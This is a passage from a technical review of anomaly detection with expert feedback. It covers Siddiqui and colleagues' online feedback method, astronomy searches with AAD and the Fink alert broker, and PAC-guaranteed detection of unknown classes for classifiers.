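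Zha and colleagues report that their system significantly outperformed existing feedback methods on 24 datasets, without further tuning for each new dataset. This suggests that greedy querying misses some anomalies. But the reward still depends on the number of anomalies found, so a tenth copy of a familiar attack adds as much as the first example of a new one. The system may explore more than AAD does, but only to the extent that exploring increases the total number of anomalies found.

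Das and colleagues dealt with variety more directly. Their method takes the ten top-ranked points, finds a small set of tree regions that covers them, and shows the analyst three points whose regions overlap as little as possible. On most datasets, these three points came from more classes than either the top three or three picked at random from the ten. The method also found about as many anomalies as the greedy one on the datasets for which the study reports that comparison.

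Choosing varied candidates may therefore have little downside when the different kinds of anomaly all rank near the top of the list. It does not help find the new attack in the example above, because all the candidates come from the top ten. To find such cases, an analyst would have to use some queries on points that the detector scores as ordinary, and most of those queries would find no anomalies.

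## Feedback as online learning in 2018, and its use by real experts

AAD revisits all earlier verdicts each time the analyst gives a new one, so every update takes longer than the last. In 2018, *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, by Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, replaced this with a method that uses each verdict once, to take a single optimization step. Three of the six authors worked at Galois, a company in Portland, Oregon, and DARPA funded the work.

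The experiments again used labelled data to simulate the analyst's feedback. Astronomers have since used AAD with feedback based on their own judgement, and their searches ran into problems that cannot appear in such simulations.

### One step per verdict

The method applies to any detector whose score is a weighted sum. For Isolation Forest, it gives a cost to every edge, which is the link between a node and the next one down. A point's path cost is the total cost of the edges it passes through in all the trees, and a low path cost means a high anomaly score. Every edge costs 1 at first, so the starting ranking is exactly that of Isolation Forest. The method then repeats four steps:

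1. Show the analyst the unjudged point with the lowest path cost.
2. If the verdict is "nominal", add *η* (eta, the step size) to the cost of every edge on the point's path. If it is "anomaly", subtract *η* from each.
3. Count any cost below zero as zero when scoring.
4. Remove the judged point, rank the others again and return to step 1.

Suppose there is one tree and *η* is 1. Employees A and B print a lot, C and D copy many files, and E is typical. B shares two edges with A. D shares four edges with C, and E shares one.

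| Employee | Path cost at the start | After "nominal" for A | After "anomaly" for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | judged | judged |
| B | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | judged |
| D | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The first verdict raises the weight of A's three edges from 1 to 2, which moves B down the list and leaves C at the top. When the analyst confirms C, the weight of the five edges on C's path drops to 0. Only the two edges that D doesn't share with C now count toward its total, so D comes next.

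Unlike AAD, this method immediately raises similar points in the ranking when the analyst confirms that the top-ranked point is an anomaly. Every verdict, early or late, changes the edge weights by the same amount, and a later verdict on a similar point can reverse an earlier mistake on the edges the two points share.

### The losses and the regret guarantee

Siddiqui and colleagues derived the rule from online convex optimisation, a framework in which an algorithm has to choose its weights in each round before it learns how that round's loss depends on them. Let *y* be 1 for "anomaly" and −1 for "nominal". The simpler of their two losses, the linear loss, is

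*f*(*w*) = *y* × (path cost of the queried point under the weights *w*).

The loss is high when a confirmed anomaly has a high path cost or a nominal point has a low one. The additions and subtractions in step 2 move the weights in the direction that reduces this loss fastest.

The log-likelihood loss first turns the scores into probabilities,

*P*(*x*) = exp(−cost of *x*) / Σ exp(−cost of *x*′),

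where the sum runs over all the points. The loss is −*y* log *P*(*x*). Because the probabilities add up to one, lowering one point's probability must raise that of others. This loss uses information from the whole dataset but takes more computation. The group also tried the logistic loss common in classification, which never did better than the linear one.

The framework measures success by regret, the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight:

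Regret(*T*) = Σ *f*ₜ(*w*ₜ) − min Σ *f*ₜ(*w*),

where both sums run over *T* rounds and the minimum is over all allowed weights *w*. With a suitable step size, regret grows no faster than the square root of *T*. The bound on the average regret per round therefore halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

This guarantee is weak evidence of how many anomalies the analyst will find. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the losses are only proxies and can be low even if no anomaly reaches the top of the list within a practical number of rounds. The hindsight comparison also uses only the points that the method showed the analyst, so regret doesn't account for the different points that better weights might have shown.

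The theoretical guarantee also has technical gaps. It requires a step size proportional to 1/√*T*, but the main experiments kept it at 1. With the linear loss, raising the weights on a nominal point's path reduces the loss without limit, so the "best" weights exist only if something bounds them. The guarantee also requires convex losses, which are bowl-shaped or flat. The paper describes the log-likelihood loss as convex, but this is true only for an "anomaly" verdict. Most early verdicts are "nominal", and for these the loss curves the other way, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

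### Benchmark results

Siddiqui and colleagues' method was attractive in practice mainly because it was simple. Its only setting is the step size, whereas AAD, as they ran it, needed several. With the linear loss, an update changes only the edges on the queried point's path, regardless of how many verdicts came before. They describe the method as much faster than AAD but give no timings.

They first ran 100 rounds of feedback on six of the eight datasets from the AAD tests. With few exceptions, feedback increased the number of anomalies found, and sometimes more than doubled it. Both versions of the new method beat AAD on the thyroid, mammography and yeast data, roughly matched it on forest cover and cardiotocography, and did slightly worse on abalone.

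A larger test used 120 to 300 of the group's own benchmarks from each of six mothersets, all with 1% anomalies. The log-likelihood version did at least as well as AAD on all six mothersets and better on at least four. The linear version did better than AAD on at least two. On abalone, however, AAD and the linear version found fewer anomalies than the plain forest, by less than one on average. These benchmarks were hard for every method. Even with feedback, the methods typically found only about 5 to 15 anomalies in 100 queries, depending on the motherset.

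With step sizes from 0.05 to 10, the method beat the plain forest on the three mothersets that the paper shows, though it did less well at the extremes than at 1.

The group also tested learning from only one kind of verdict. Using only "nominal" verdicts generally beat no feedback, but sometimes fell well short of using both kinds. Using only confirmed anomalies sometimes started more slowly than using only nominal verdicts, then overtook it. On the spambase motherset (junk email), anomaly-only feedback also beat using both kinds. Siddiqui and colleagues infer that the anomalies form clusters, so finding one leads to others. This is encouraging for finding known kinds of anomaly, but it means that part of the gain comes from finding anomalies similar to those already confirmed.

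### Attacks on three computers

The security test used attacks staged by a red team in DARPA's Transparent Computing programme. Over three to five days, the team attacked two computers running FreeBSD server and one running Ubuntu desktop, while all three did harmless work meant to resemble normal use. The detector had to find the malicious entities, which could be processes, files or network connections. These made up about 0.01% to 0.07% of all entities, a much smaller share than in the AAD tests.

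Domain experts designed 20 "views" of the data, each a set of features that might be useful together, such as those describing how a process accesses files. The experts did not know which views would help. The group built 100 trees for each view and joined them into a forest of 2,000. Feedback could then raise or lower the influence of whole views as well as single regions. AAD's code could not combine trees in this way, so the test did not include it.

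The table shows how many entities the analyst had to examine, on average, to reach the first malicious one.

| Computer | Entities | Malicious | No feedback | Linear | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137,000 | 42 | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 2.7 ± 0.7 | 12.9 ± 6.3 |
| 2 | 372,000 | 51 | 61.8 ± 26.9 | 8.1 ± 1.1 | 32.2 ± 22.7 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 51 | 41.4 ± 1.1 | 21 ± 3.5 | 20.6 ± 3.5 |

The linear version reduced the search by a factor of about 16 on the first computer, 8 on the second and 2 on the third. Every verdict before the first success is "nominal", so all of this gain came from learning which false alarms to avoid. The paper gives the example of the password file, which has a different access pattern from other system files for reasons any analyst knows.

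After 500 rounds, the best version had found only around 8, 12 and 6 malicious entities on the three computers and had missed most of the others. Siddiqui and colleagues expected this, because many entities involved in an attack behave normally. They see the detector as a way to find a starting point for an investigation. That seems a reasonable aim, since one malicious process can lead an analyst to the files and connections it used.

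The red team described its attacks only after the researchers had submitted their results. The researchers then used the descriptions to label the data and simulate the analyst, so the feedback results come from a later experiment, not the blind exercise. The simulated analyst also immediately recognised every malicious entity. Siddiqui and colleagues call clear explanations for the analyst the next critical component, and suggest that analysts might one day give feedback on the explanations as well as the verdicts.

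### The reply from AAD's developer

Shubhomoy Das, who had moved to Washington State University, disputes the comparison. Das says the 2018 paper tested an outdated version of AAD, and that users now choose only one setting, the expected fraction of anomalies *τ*, because the penalties are all fixed at 1. Das also sees the linear version's success as support for AAD's approach, since both methods start from equal weights, stay fairly close to them and query the top-ranked point.

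Das reran the comparison with newer code for both methods. The rerun omits the forest cover and KDD Cup data because the rival program crashed when set to run 3,000 rounds of feedback. These are the two largest datasets from the AAD tests, so the rerun has no results where a fast update should matter most. The people who ran each comparison were also defending their own method, so neither is enough to show which method is better.

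Das continued the work with Janardhan Rao Doppa and others. They used tree regions to choose varied queries, and the same regions can also describe a group of anomalies. Each region is a box with limits on a few features, so a small set of boxes that covers the group can be read as a short list of rules, such as "more than 150 pages printed and less than two hours logged in". Unlike a sequential feature explanation, such a rule covers many points and gives the actual limits. Das and Doppa also applied a loss like AAD's to a neural network, whereas the 2018 method requires the score to be a weighted sum.

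### Astronomers as the analysts

Astronomy suits this kind of feedback because surveys record far more objects than anyone can inspect, and confirming one unusual object may require time on a large telescope. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* compared random sampling, Isolation Forest and AAD on light curves, which record an object's brightness over time. One dataset contained 7,223 simulated objects with known labels, and the other contained 1,999 real objects from a public supernova catalogue. For the real data, two supernova experts who had not helped develop the method investigated each candidate, consulting the literature where necessary.

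| Data | Candidates per method | Random | Isolation Forest | AAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 145 | 3 | 11 | 117 |
| Real | 40 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

The simulated anomalies included 184 pair-instability supernovae, a predicted type of explosion of very massive stars, and 45 binary microlensing events, in which the gravity of a pair of objects magnifies a star behind them. AAD found 112 of these supernovae but only five of the microlensing events, while Isolation Forest found seven of the microlensing events. None of the three methods found any of the 47 Ia-91bg supernovae, a rare type. Nearly all of AAD's advantage therefore came from one common kind of anomaly. When the researchers counted only microlensing events as anomalies, AAD found 11, which shows that it can adapt to a narrower interest.

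On the real data, the gain of about 80% is five extra objects in a single run, so chance may explain some of it. One of AAD's 11 objects also seems to have been counted by mistake, because the study's rules excluded non-physical effects and, according to the notes, the object's odd appearance came from wrong measurements.

The two lists of real anomalies share only one object, a microlensing event that AAD reached at the 14th query and Isolation Forest ranked 33rd. Five of AAD's finds were of the Ia-91bg type. Isolation Forest's list was shorter but more varied, and included three superluminous supernovae (explosions at least ten times brighter than normal) that AAD did not show. Feedback led to more real anomalies being found, but it also directed the experts towards objects like those they had already confirmed.

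### Thirty objects per field

SNAD, the team behind this comparison, then applied AAD to real data from the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a telescope survey in California. *Supernova search with active learning in ZTF DR3* (Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues, 2022) describes how they divided about 26.5 million light curves into 70 fields of sky and ran AAD separately on each field, with a budget of 30 objects per field. The experts answered "yes" to anything that looked like a supernova and "no" to everything else.

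The team inspected 2,100 objects and found 104 (about 5%) that looked like supernovae. Of these, 57 were new to the international register of such events, and 15 of the new ones had never appeared in the survey's own alerts. Most of the new finds are candidates, because the team classified them by the shape of their light curves without taking spectra.

The search found no supernovae in half of the fields, including the three with more than a million objects each. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues suggest that 30 queries may have been too few for AAD to adapt in those three, and they recommend more queries for larger fields. AAD also had to start learning again 70 times because it was run separately on each field.

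The team points out that 21% of its spectroscopically confirmed supernovae (seven of 34) belonged to rare types, compared with about 10% of those that all groups found in the same survey over the same period. But this sample is small. The team also didn't run a comparison search without feedback, so the results are evidence that experts can work productively with AAD, but weaker evidence of how much the feedback contributed.

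SNAD has since released Coniferest, a software library that contains Isolation Forest, AAD and PineForest, the team's own feedback method. In a 2026 overview, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues report a PineForest search for superluminous supernovae among about 14 million objects. The team started the method with eight confirmed examples so that it could learn from them before the search found any. The experts then examined 120 candidates and identified eight likely superluminous supernovae, two of them previously unreported.

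### Artefacts at the top of the list

In the fields that contained supernovae, about 45% of the objects AAD showed the experts were artefacts, such as camera faults or satellite tracks. The artefacts look extreme in many different ways, so rejecting one kind doesn't help the detector filter out the others.

Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2024), in *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection*, tested a remedy. They trained a random forest on 3,311 objects that SNAD's experts had labelled in earlier searches, and it separated artefacts from real objects with an AUC of 0.94. They added its output, a real-bogus score, to the 54 features that already described each light curve. They did not use the score to discard objects, because that might have removed a real discovery. They then inspected the first 100 objects from each method, in three runs with different random trees. The expert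 said "yes" to any real astronomical event and "no" to any artefact.

| Artefacts among 100 objects | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 11 | 48 | 22 |
| Isolation Forest with the score | 10 | 34 | 14 |
| AAD | 27 | 59 | 12 |
| AAD with the score | 3 | 21 | 15 |

Without the extra feature, AAD showed the expert more artefacts than Isolation Forest did in two of the three runs, even though the expert rejected every one. With the feature, the total number of artefacts over the three runs fell from 98 to 39 for AAD and from 81 to 58 for Isolation Forest.

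The difference arises because AAD can only reweight the regions that the trees define. Semenikhin and colleagues checked which objects fell into each leaf and found that, without the score, no leaf separated artefacts from real objects well. With the score, a few leaves contained mostly artefacts, and AAD could rank the objects in them lower. Isolation Forest only averages path lengths, so it cannot single out such leaves. Three runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect, especially as the number of artefacts varied widely between them. Still, the result suggests that feedback needs features that reflect the distinction the expert is making.

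### Nightly alerts from Fink

Fink is a broker, a system that receives alerts from a telescope survey, adds information and passes on the ones that astronomers may want. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that has run since January 2023. Every night it ranks ZTF's alerts with Isolation Forest and sends the ten most anomalous to experts through messaging apps.

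In its first year, the service led to 30 previously unreported supernovae and nine new dwarf novae, which are double stars that flare up repeatedly. At ten alerts a night, or about 3,650 a year including repeats, these finds make up roughly 1% of the alerts. The plain forest flagged them without using feedback.

The most unusual find was probably SN 2023mtp, a supernova that brightened about two and a half months before its main explosion. No single supernova type fits all four of its spectra, and none of 228,016 simulated explosions reproduces its light curve well.

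Many of the other supernovae reached the top of the list because of how ZTF detects changes. It subtracts an older reference image from a new one, and for 29 of the 33 supernovae that the service flagged, the reference image included the explosion, so the later images seemed to show something missing. By then it was too late to take a spectrum. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues count these events as discoveries but also list them as contaminants, along with fast-moving stars that have shifted since the reference image was taken. Asteroids were also a frequent false alarm until the service began to require at least four measurements in each colour.

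Volunteers gave feedback through a public channel, where they can react to an alert with a thumbs up for "anomaly" or a thumbs down for "nominal". By 27 January 2026, 31 volunteers had given 789 reactions to alerts in red light and 744 in green. The team uses these reactions to retrain a separate model with AAD.

Eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that regularly pass in front of each other, were the only class with enough unanimous reactions from the volunteers. The volunteers had labelled every one nominal, and most of these alerts dropped out of the top ranks after retraining. This confirms that the model learned from the volunteers' labels. However, the test ranked the same alerts the volunteers had labelled, so it doesn't show how well the model handles unlabelled eclipsing binaries.

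### Experts who disagree

The volunteers gave mixed verdicts on most other classes. Dwarf novae were the largest class both among the alerts marked as anomalies and among those marked as nominal. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the stars, because the counts are for whole classes rather than for several people judging the same alert. But Pruzhinskaya and colleagues attribute it mainly to the lack of an agreed definition of an anomaly.

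SNAD's definition of an anomaly varied between searches. In the catalogue comparison, the experts wanted only unusual supernovae and objects that were not supernovae at all. In the search of 70 fields, an ordinary supernova counted as a success, and in the artefact experiment, any real event counted. The yields are therefore a poor guide to which search worked best.

The team's 2026 overview divides anomalies into three groups: rare members of known classes, things that theory predicts but nobody has confirmed, and "unknown-unknowns" that no theory predicts. Most of the finds it reports belong to the first group, and one candidate pair-instability supernova belongs to the second. The Institute's proposal was about the third group, which is the hardest to find through feedback because an expert's "yes" mainly promotes objects similar to those already confirmed.

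Disagreement is a particular problem when several people train one model. Under the 2018 linear rule, if one expert calls a dwarf nova an anomaly and another calls a very similar one nominal, the second verdict restores the weights that the first lowered on the edges the two objects share, so the model would learn almost nothing from the two experts. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues therefore plan a personal model for each expert in Fink. That would keep opposing interests apart, but each model would have fewer verdicts to learn from. Shared equally, the 1,533 reactions so far come to about 49 per volunteer, split between two colours.

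## Detecting unfamiliar inputs to an AI system, with guarantees

The detectors described so far rank data for a person to examine. The Institute's grant had proposed using a detector differently, to check the inputs to another AI system and raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in that system's training data.

An insect classifier built at Oregon State shows why such an alarm matters. As Dietterich (2024) explains in *AI in Open Worlds*, the mix of species in a stream indicates which pollutants have been in the water, so the team wanted to identify specimens automatically from photographs. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of insects, and the classifier was about 90% accurate. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. The classifier had to assign everything to one of its 54 groups.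 In 2011 a simple estimate suggested that an alarm for new species would miss 20% of them and go off for 20% of familiar insects. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable unless this problem was solved.

### Confident answers about unknown objects

Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists several reasons why a classifier may not be competent to classify an input. The input may be ambiguous, resemble training examples with unreliable labels, or resemble few training examples. It may also belong to a class that was absent from the training data, which is the open category problem. A classifier can indicate that an input is ambiguous by dividing its probability between two classes, but it cannot assign any probability to an unknown class because the probabilities of the known classes always add up to one.

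Conformal prediction, which the grant proposed to extend, seems to offer a way out because it can reject every class. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled examples and measure how badly each one fits its own label.
2. For a new input, try every label in turn.
3. Keep the labels that fit better than the worst-fitting 5% of the examples from step 1.

With this 5% cut-off, the guaranteed accuracy is 95%. If no label fits, the set is empty, which could serve as the alarm.

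In the first year of the grant, the team tested this idea on random forests and neural networks. Kumar reports that conformal prediction worked very well when every test object belonged to a known class, achieving the guaranteed accuracy and rarely returning an empty set. The team then added objects from new classes. As the training data grew, the random forest came to assign these objects to known classes with very high confidence. The team saw a similar effect when they gave characters from the computer game NetHack to a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

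Kumar gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear, but its direction is plausible. Classifiers of this kind learn only what separates the known classes from each other. More data sharpens those boundaries, but the classifier still assigns every new object to a known class. If it distinguishes cats from dogs by the shape of their ears, it will use a rabbit's ears to label it a cat or a dog. More examples of cats and dogs won't fix this, so the team needed a separate anomaly detector to decide which inputs to pass to the classifier.

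### How much data the detector needs

The rare-pattern theory of Siddiqui and colleagues gives a bound on how much data such a detector needs to flag the points that fall in unusually empty regions, or patterns. Suppose that 250 trees with 16 leaves each define 4,000 patterns, and that each pattern covers at least a sixteenth of the space. For a margin of error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the detector needs

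2 / (0.1² × (1/16)²) × log(2 × 4,000 / 0.05) ≈ 51,200 × 12 ≈ **613,000 points**.

In the experiments, performance levelled off at around 1,024 points, so the bound is very cautious.

A second version of the theorem covers infinite collections of patterns, such as all possible boxes. It replaces the number of patterns with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the patterns can divide up in every possible way. For *d* features, the VC dimension is 2*d* for boxes and at most (*d*² + 3*d*)/2 for ellipsoids, so with 100 features it is 200 for boxes and at most 5,150 for ellipsoids. The lower value for boxes may help explain why Isolation Forest, which uses them, works well with many features and little data.

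Siddiqui and colleagues also built the simplest detector the theory suggests, which scores a point by the rarest pattern it falls into. It matched or beat Isolation Forest on the forest cover and shuttle data and did slightly worse on the particle data. On forest cover, it did better using patterns with a single cut than patterns with up to ten cuts, because the extra patterns found points that were rare in ways the labels did not reflect. In supervised learning, by contrast, a richer set of patterns should do at least as well once there is enough data.

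The group used the same mismatch to explain why performance sometimes fell as the data grew. According to Kumar, the decline began after 500 to 2,000 points, and the team was still studying it. The paper adds that results from small samples varied widely and happened to lean towards scores that matched the labels better. This describes what happened on the shuttle data, but it doesn't explain why small samples should lean that way or predict which datasets will show the decline.

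The theory also falls short of a safety guarantee because it covers only the detection of outliers, and an insect of a new species may not be an outlier.

### Recovering the scores of unknown objects

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* gives a guarantee about objects from unknown classes, which it calls "aliens". "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with high probability and within a margin of error. The paper lists the Institute's grant among its funding sources.

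A system raises an alarm when an object's anomaly score exceeds a threshold. This threshold is easy to set for a chosen rate of false alarms because there are plenty of nominal points (here, objects from known classes). Setting it to catch 95% of the aliens is harder because nobody has labelled any aliens. The solution uses a clean sample, which contains only nominal points, and an unlabelled mixture, such as recordings from cars on ordinary roads, in which a fraction *α* of the objects are aliens.

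Let *F*₀(*x*) be the share of nominal points that score *x* or less, *F*ₐ(*x*) the same share for aliens, and *F*ₘ(*x*) the share for the mixture. Then

*F*ₘ(*x*) = (1 − *α*) *F*₀(*x*) + *α* *F*ₐ(*x*),

and rearranging gives the one quantity that nobody can measure directly:

*F*ₐ(*x*) = [*F*ₘ(*x*) − (1 − *α*) *F*₀(*x*)] / *α*.

The algorithm trains a detector on the clean sample, scores both samples, computes *F*ₐ at every score, and picks the highest threshold at which the estimated share of missed aliens is within the target. A detector tends to give its own training points low anomaly scores, so the team scored each clean point using only the trees that were not trained on it.

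For example, suppose the mixture contains 10,000 objects, of which 10% are aliens, and 8,150 of the objects score no more than some threshold B. In the clean sample, 90% of the points score no more than B, so the 9,000 nominal points in the mixture should account for about 8,100 of the 8,150, which leaves 50 aliens. An alarm set at B therefore misses 50 of the 1,000 aliens, or 5%, and catches 95%, although nobody knows which of the 8,150 objects are the missed aliens. It also goes off for 10% of the nominal points, so the operator would have to check 1,850 alarms to find 950 aliens.

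### What happens if the share is wrong

The calculation requires a value for *α*. The following table extends the example to three thresholds and shows the algorithm's results if the user assumes that aliens make up 9%, 10% or 11% of the mixture. The true share is 10%.

| Threshold | Nominal points at or below | Mixture at or below | Missed aliens, assuming 9% | Assuming 10% (correct) | Assuming 11% |
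|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lowest) | 50% | 45.02% | −5.3% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| B | 90% | 81.5% | −4.4% | 5% | 12.7% |
| C (highest) | 94% | 85.9% | 4.0% | 13% | 20.4% |

If the target is to miss at most 5% of the aliens, the correct assumption gives threshold B. Assuming 9% gives threshold C, which misses 13% of the aliens, while assuming 11% gives threshold A, which catches nearly all the aliens but also flags half of the nominal points.

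The guarantee therefore holds for any upper bound on *α*, but not for an underestimate. It also requires the detector to be "admissible", meaning that for every score, the share of mixture points at or below it is no larger than the share of nominal points at or below it. Most reasonable detectors should meet this condition, because aliens tend to score higher than nominal points.

An overestimate of *α* raises the false alarm rate because it counts some ordinary objects as aliens. In the example, one in eleven of the supposed aliens is really ordinary, and the threshold has to drop a long way to catch enough of them. Overstating *α* by up to one percentage point had the same effect in experiments on real data, raising the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

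The negative percentages in the table are impossible because a share can't be less than zero. Small samples can also produce negative values by chance. The team tried to correct them by fitting the nearest valid curve, but this didn't help. In one simulation with 10,000 points in each sample and 10% aliens, the correction raised the detection rate from 97.5% to 98.9% and the false alarm rate from 8.8% to 43.3%.

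### The size of the samples

Let *q* be the share of missed aliens that the algorithm aims for, *ε* an extra allowance for sampling error, and *δ* the chance that the guarantee fails. The system will miss at most *q* + *ε* of the aliens if each of the two samples contains more than

*n* = ½ × log(2 / (1 − √(1 − *δ*))) × (1/*ε*)² × ((2 − *α*)/*α*)²

points. With 10% aliens and a 5% chance of failure, catching 95% of the aliens takes about 493,000 points in each sample if *q* is 0.01 and *ε* is 0.04. With 1% aliens, it takes about 54 million. Most of the difference comes from dividing by *α*, which magnifies any error in the two measured shares.

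In the interview with the Institute, Dietterich said the method could guarantee, with high probability, that it would find 99% of new objects. The theorem supports this, but when the proportion of aliens is 10%, it requires about 32 million points in each sample if the permitted 1% of misses is split equally between *q* and *ε*. That is more than an insect survey would collect, though a large fleet of cars might reach it.

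The method works with far less data than its formal guarantee requires. In simulations with nine features, the team created aliens by shifting three or four randomly chosen features. With a target detection rate of 98%, 10,000 points in each sample, and aliens making up 10% of the mixture, the algorithm caught 97.5% of aliens on average. Under the theorem, guaranteeing the rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved would have required about 862,000 points. When aliens made up only 1% of the mixture, the average fell to 93% with 10,000 points and 71% with 100, where a typical mixture contains one alien.

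### False alarms on real data

The team also tested the method on six UCI datasets and two image collections, treating some classes as known and the rest as aliens, and aiming to catch 95% of the aliens. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) extended the 2018 paper and repeated these experiments.

In the rerun, detection rates on the UCI data were between 88% and 96%, and close to 95% on the largest datasets. These rates are much higher than the theorem's guarantee, which is only about 67% for samples of 10,000 points with 10% aliens.

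The false alarm rates are more worrying. In 2018 the rates on the UCI data ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the dataset and the share of aliens. In the 2022 rerun, with different sample sizes, they ranged from 0.06% to 85%. Isolation Forest did very badly on the forest cover data, which probably accounts for the highest rates. On the two image collections, the rates ranged from about 30% to 70%.

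As these rates show, the guarantee does not limit false alarms. It holds for any detector, however poor, because the algorithm compensates by lowering the threshold. If a detector scored aliens no differently from nominal points, a threshold that caught 95% of the aliens would also flag 95% of the nominal points. The user can estimate the false alarm rate in advance from the clean sample. With 10,000 clean points, the estimate should be no more than about 1.5 percentage points too low.

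The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. In the insect survey, each one takes up a few minutes of a scientist's time. A self-driving car might slow down and pull over, but Dietterich told the Institute that no response is safe in every situation. If the unfamiliar object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, braking hard could cause a collision with the car behind. A car that reacted this way to 10% of familiar objects would be dangerous.

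### Estimating the share of aliens

The guarantee requires an upper bound on *α*, which usually cannot be computed from the data alone. Suppose 10% of a mixture is aliens. The same scores would result if 20% were aliens and half of those looked exactly like nominal points. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions, no method can compute a useful upper bound without further assumptions. The bound has to come from an expert, such as an entomologist who knows roughly how many unfamiliar species turn up in a sample.

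The data can reveal only the smallest share of aliens consistent with the scores. Liu and colleagues compared nine ways to estimate it. One of them, SPY, adds some known nominal points to the mixture as "spies" and uses their scores to decide which other points are probably nominal. It consistently overestimated *α* and caused many false alarms. The team's own method was among the best except on the forest cover data, where it seriously underestimated *α* when it used Isolation Forest's scores. They recommend computing three of the estimates, then using their own if all three agree and a more robust alternative if they don't.

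With enough data, these estimates led to detection and false alarm rates close to those obtained with the true value of *α*. They are practical, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the theorem needs an upper bound on *α* and the smallest consistent share is a lower bound. In the worked example, assuming too low a share more than doubled the number of missed aliens.

### Aliens that change

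The guarantee also assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. The threshold remains valid if the proportion of aliens changes, but not if new kinds appear. For example, a threshold set on recordings that include deer and fallen mattresses carries no guarantee for a vehicle that goes on sale the following year. The 2018 paper acknowledges that the guarantee is meaningless against an adversary, who would choose objects that the detector scores as normal.

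Even if the aliens don't change, the guarantee covers only the average detection rate across all of them. A system that catches 95% of aliens could miss every example of a type that makes up 5% of them, and that type might be the dangerous one.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. The Oregon State method meets this requirement by using a sample that already contains aliens. It therefore suits the insect survey well, because the same unlisted species turn up every year. It suits the grant's "unknown unknowns" less well, because the user must already have a sample of them and a good idea of how common they are.

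### Inside a neural network

Most of these experiments used tables of measurements. For images, a natural approach is to apply the same detectors to the features that a neural network computes just before it chooses a class. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich reported the results of a test of this approach by Risheek Garrepalli, a co-author of the open category papers. Garrepalli used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with 80 known classes and 20 new ones.

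| Anomaly score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.44 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.51 |
| Highest class probability | 0.67 |
| Spread of the class probabilities (entropy) | 0.68 |
| Highest logit | 0.72 |

Isolation Forest, which the team had chosen as the basis for its alarms, did no better than guessing. The highest logit was the best anomaly score. A logit is the raw total a network computes for each class before converting the totals into probabilities. If even the highest logit is low, no class received much support.

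Neural networks that estimate the probability density of images have a related problem. They sometimes assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those in their training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated densities.

Isolation Forest fails here because images of new classes are not outliers in the network's feature space. In an experiment with six known and four new classes, training had moved images of the known classes away from the centre of that space. Most images of new classes stayed near the centre, and others overlapped with the known classes. A detector that looks for distant points will therefore tend to flag images of known classes instead.

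### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) suggest why the highest logit works better. Each feature in the network responds to some visual detail that helps identify a known class. A new object triggers fewer of these features, so every logit is low. On this view, the network detects that familiar details are missing, not that the image contains anything new.

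To test this, they blurred the main object in photographs and watched how the features changed. A feature whose activity fell must have been responding to something on the object. If it also had a positive weight in the logit, its activity counted as evidence for the class. Features with both properties dominated the highest logit for images of new classes, as the hypothesis predicts. Dietterich reports similar results for vision transformers, a newer type of network.

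Suppose a network recognises dogs by their ears, muzzle and paws, and adds the activity of these three features to get the logit for "dog". An alarm goes off when the highest logit is below 8.

| Image | Ears | Muzzle | Paws | Logit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | No |
| Unfamiliar animal with paws | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Dog with its head behind a fence post | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
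| Dog with wings | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | No |

The alarm works for the unfamiliar animal, but it also goes off for an ordinary dog that is partly hidden. It misses the dog with wings because no feature responds to wings. Dietterich makes the same point with a winged elephant and concludes that detecting true novelty requires distances between objects or a model of how their features occur together. The older detectors provide these, but they need features that can represent the novelty.

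New classes that closely resemble known ones are also hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a network confidently misclassifies a new class as a similar one from its training data. For example, a wolf would trigger most of the features for a dog. This problem comes up constantly in the insect survey, where an unlisted species may differ from a listed one only in small details.

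In the tests that Dietterich reviews, carefully trained classifiers were also better at detecting new classes. The AUC of the highest logit ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, but even 0.91 can mean many false alarms for a system that has to catch nearly every unfamiliar object.

### How Dietterich rates the progress

Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, compares AI systems with organisations that run dangerous operations and rarely have accidents. Such organisations treat every anomaly or near miss as a sign that something may be wrong with the system. He graded the state of AI on four of the skills they need:

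| Skill | AI system alone | People and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining them | D | D |
| Improvising a solution | F | D |

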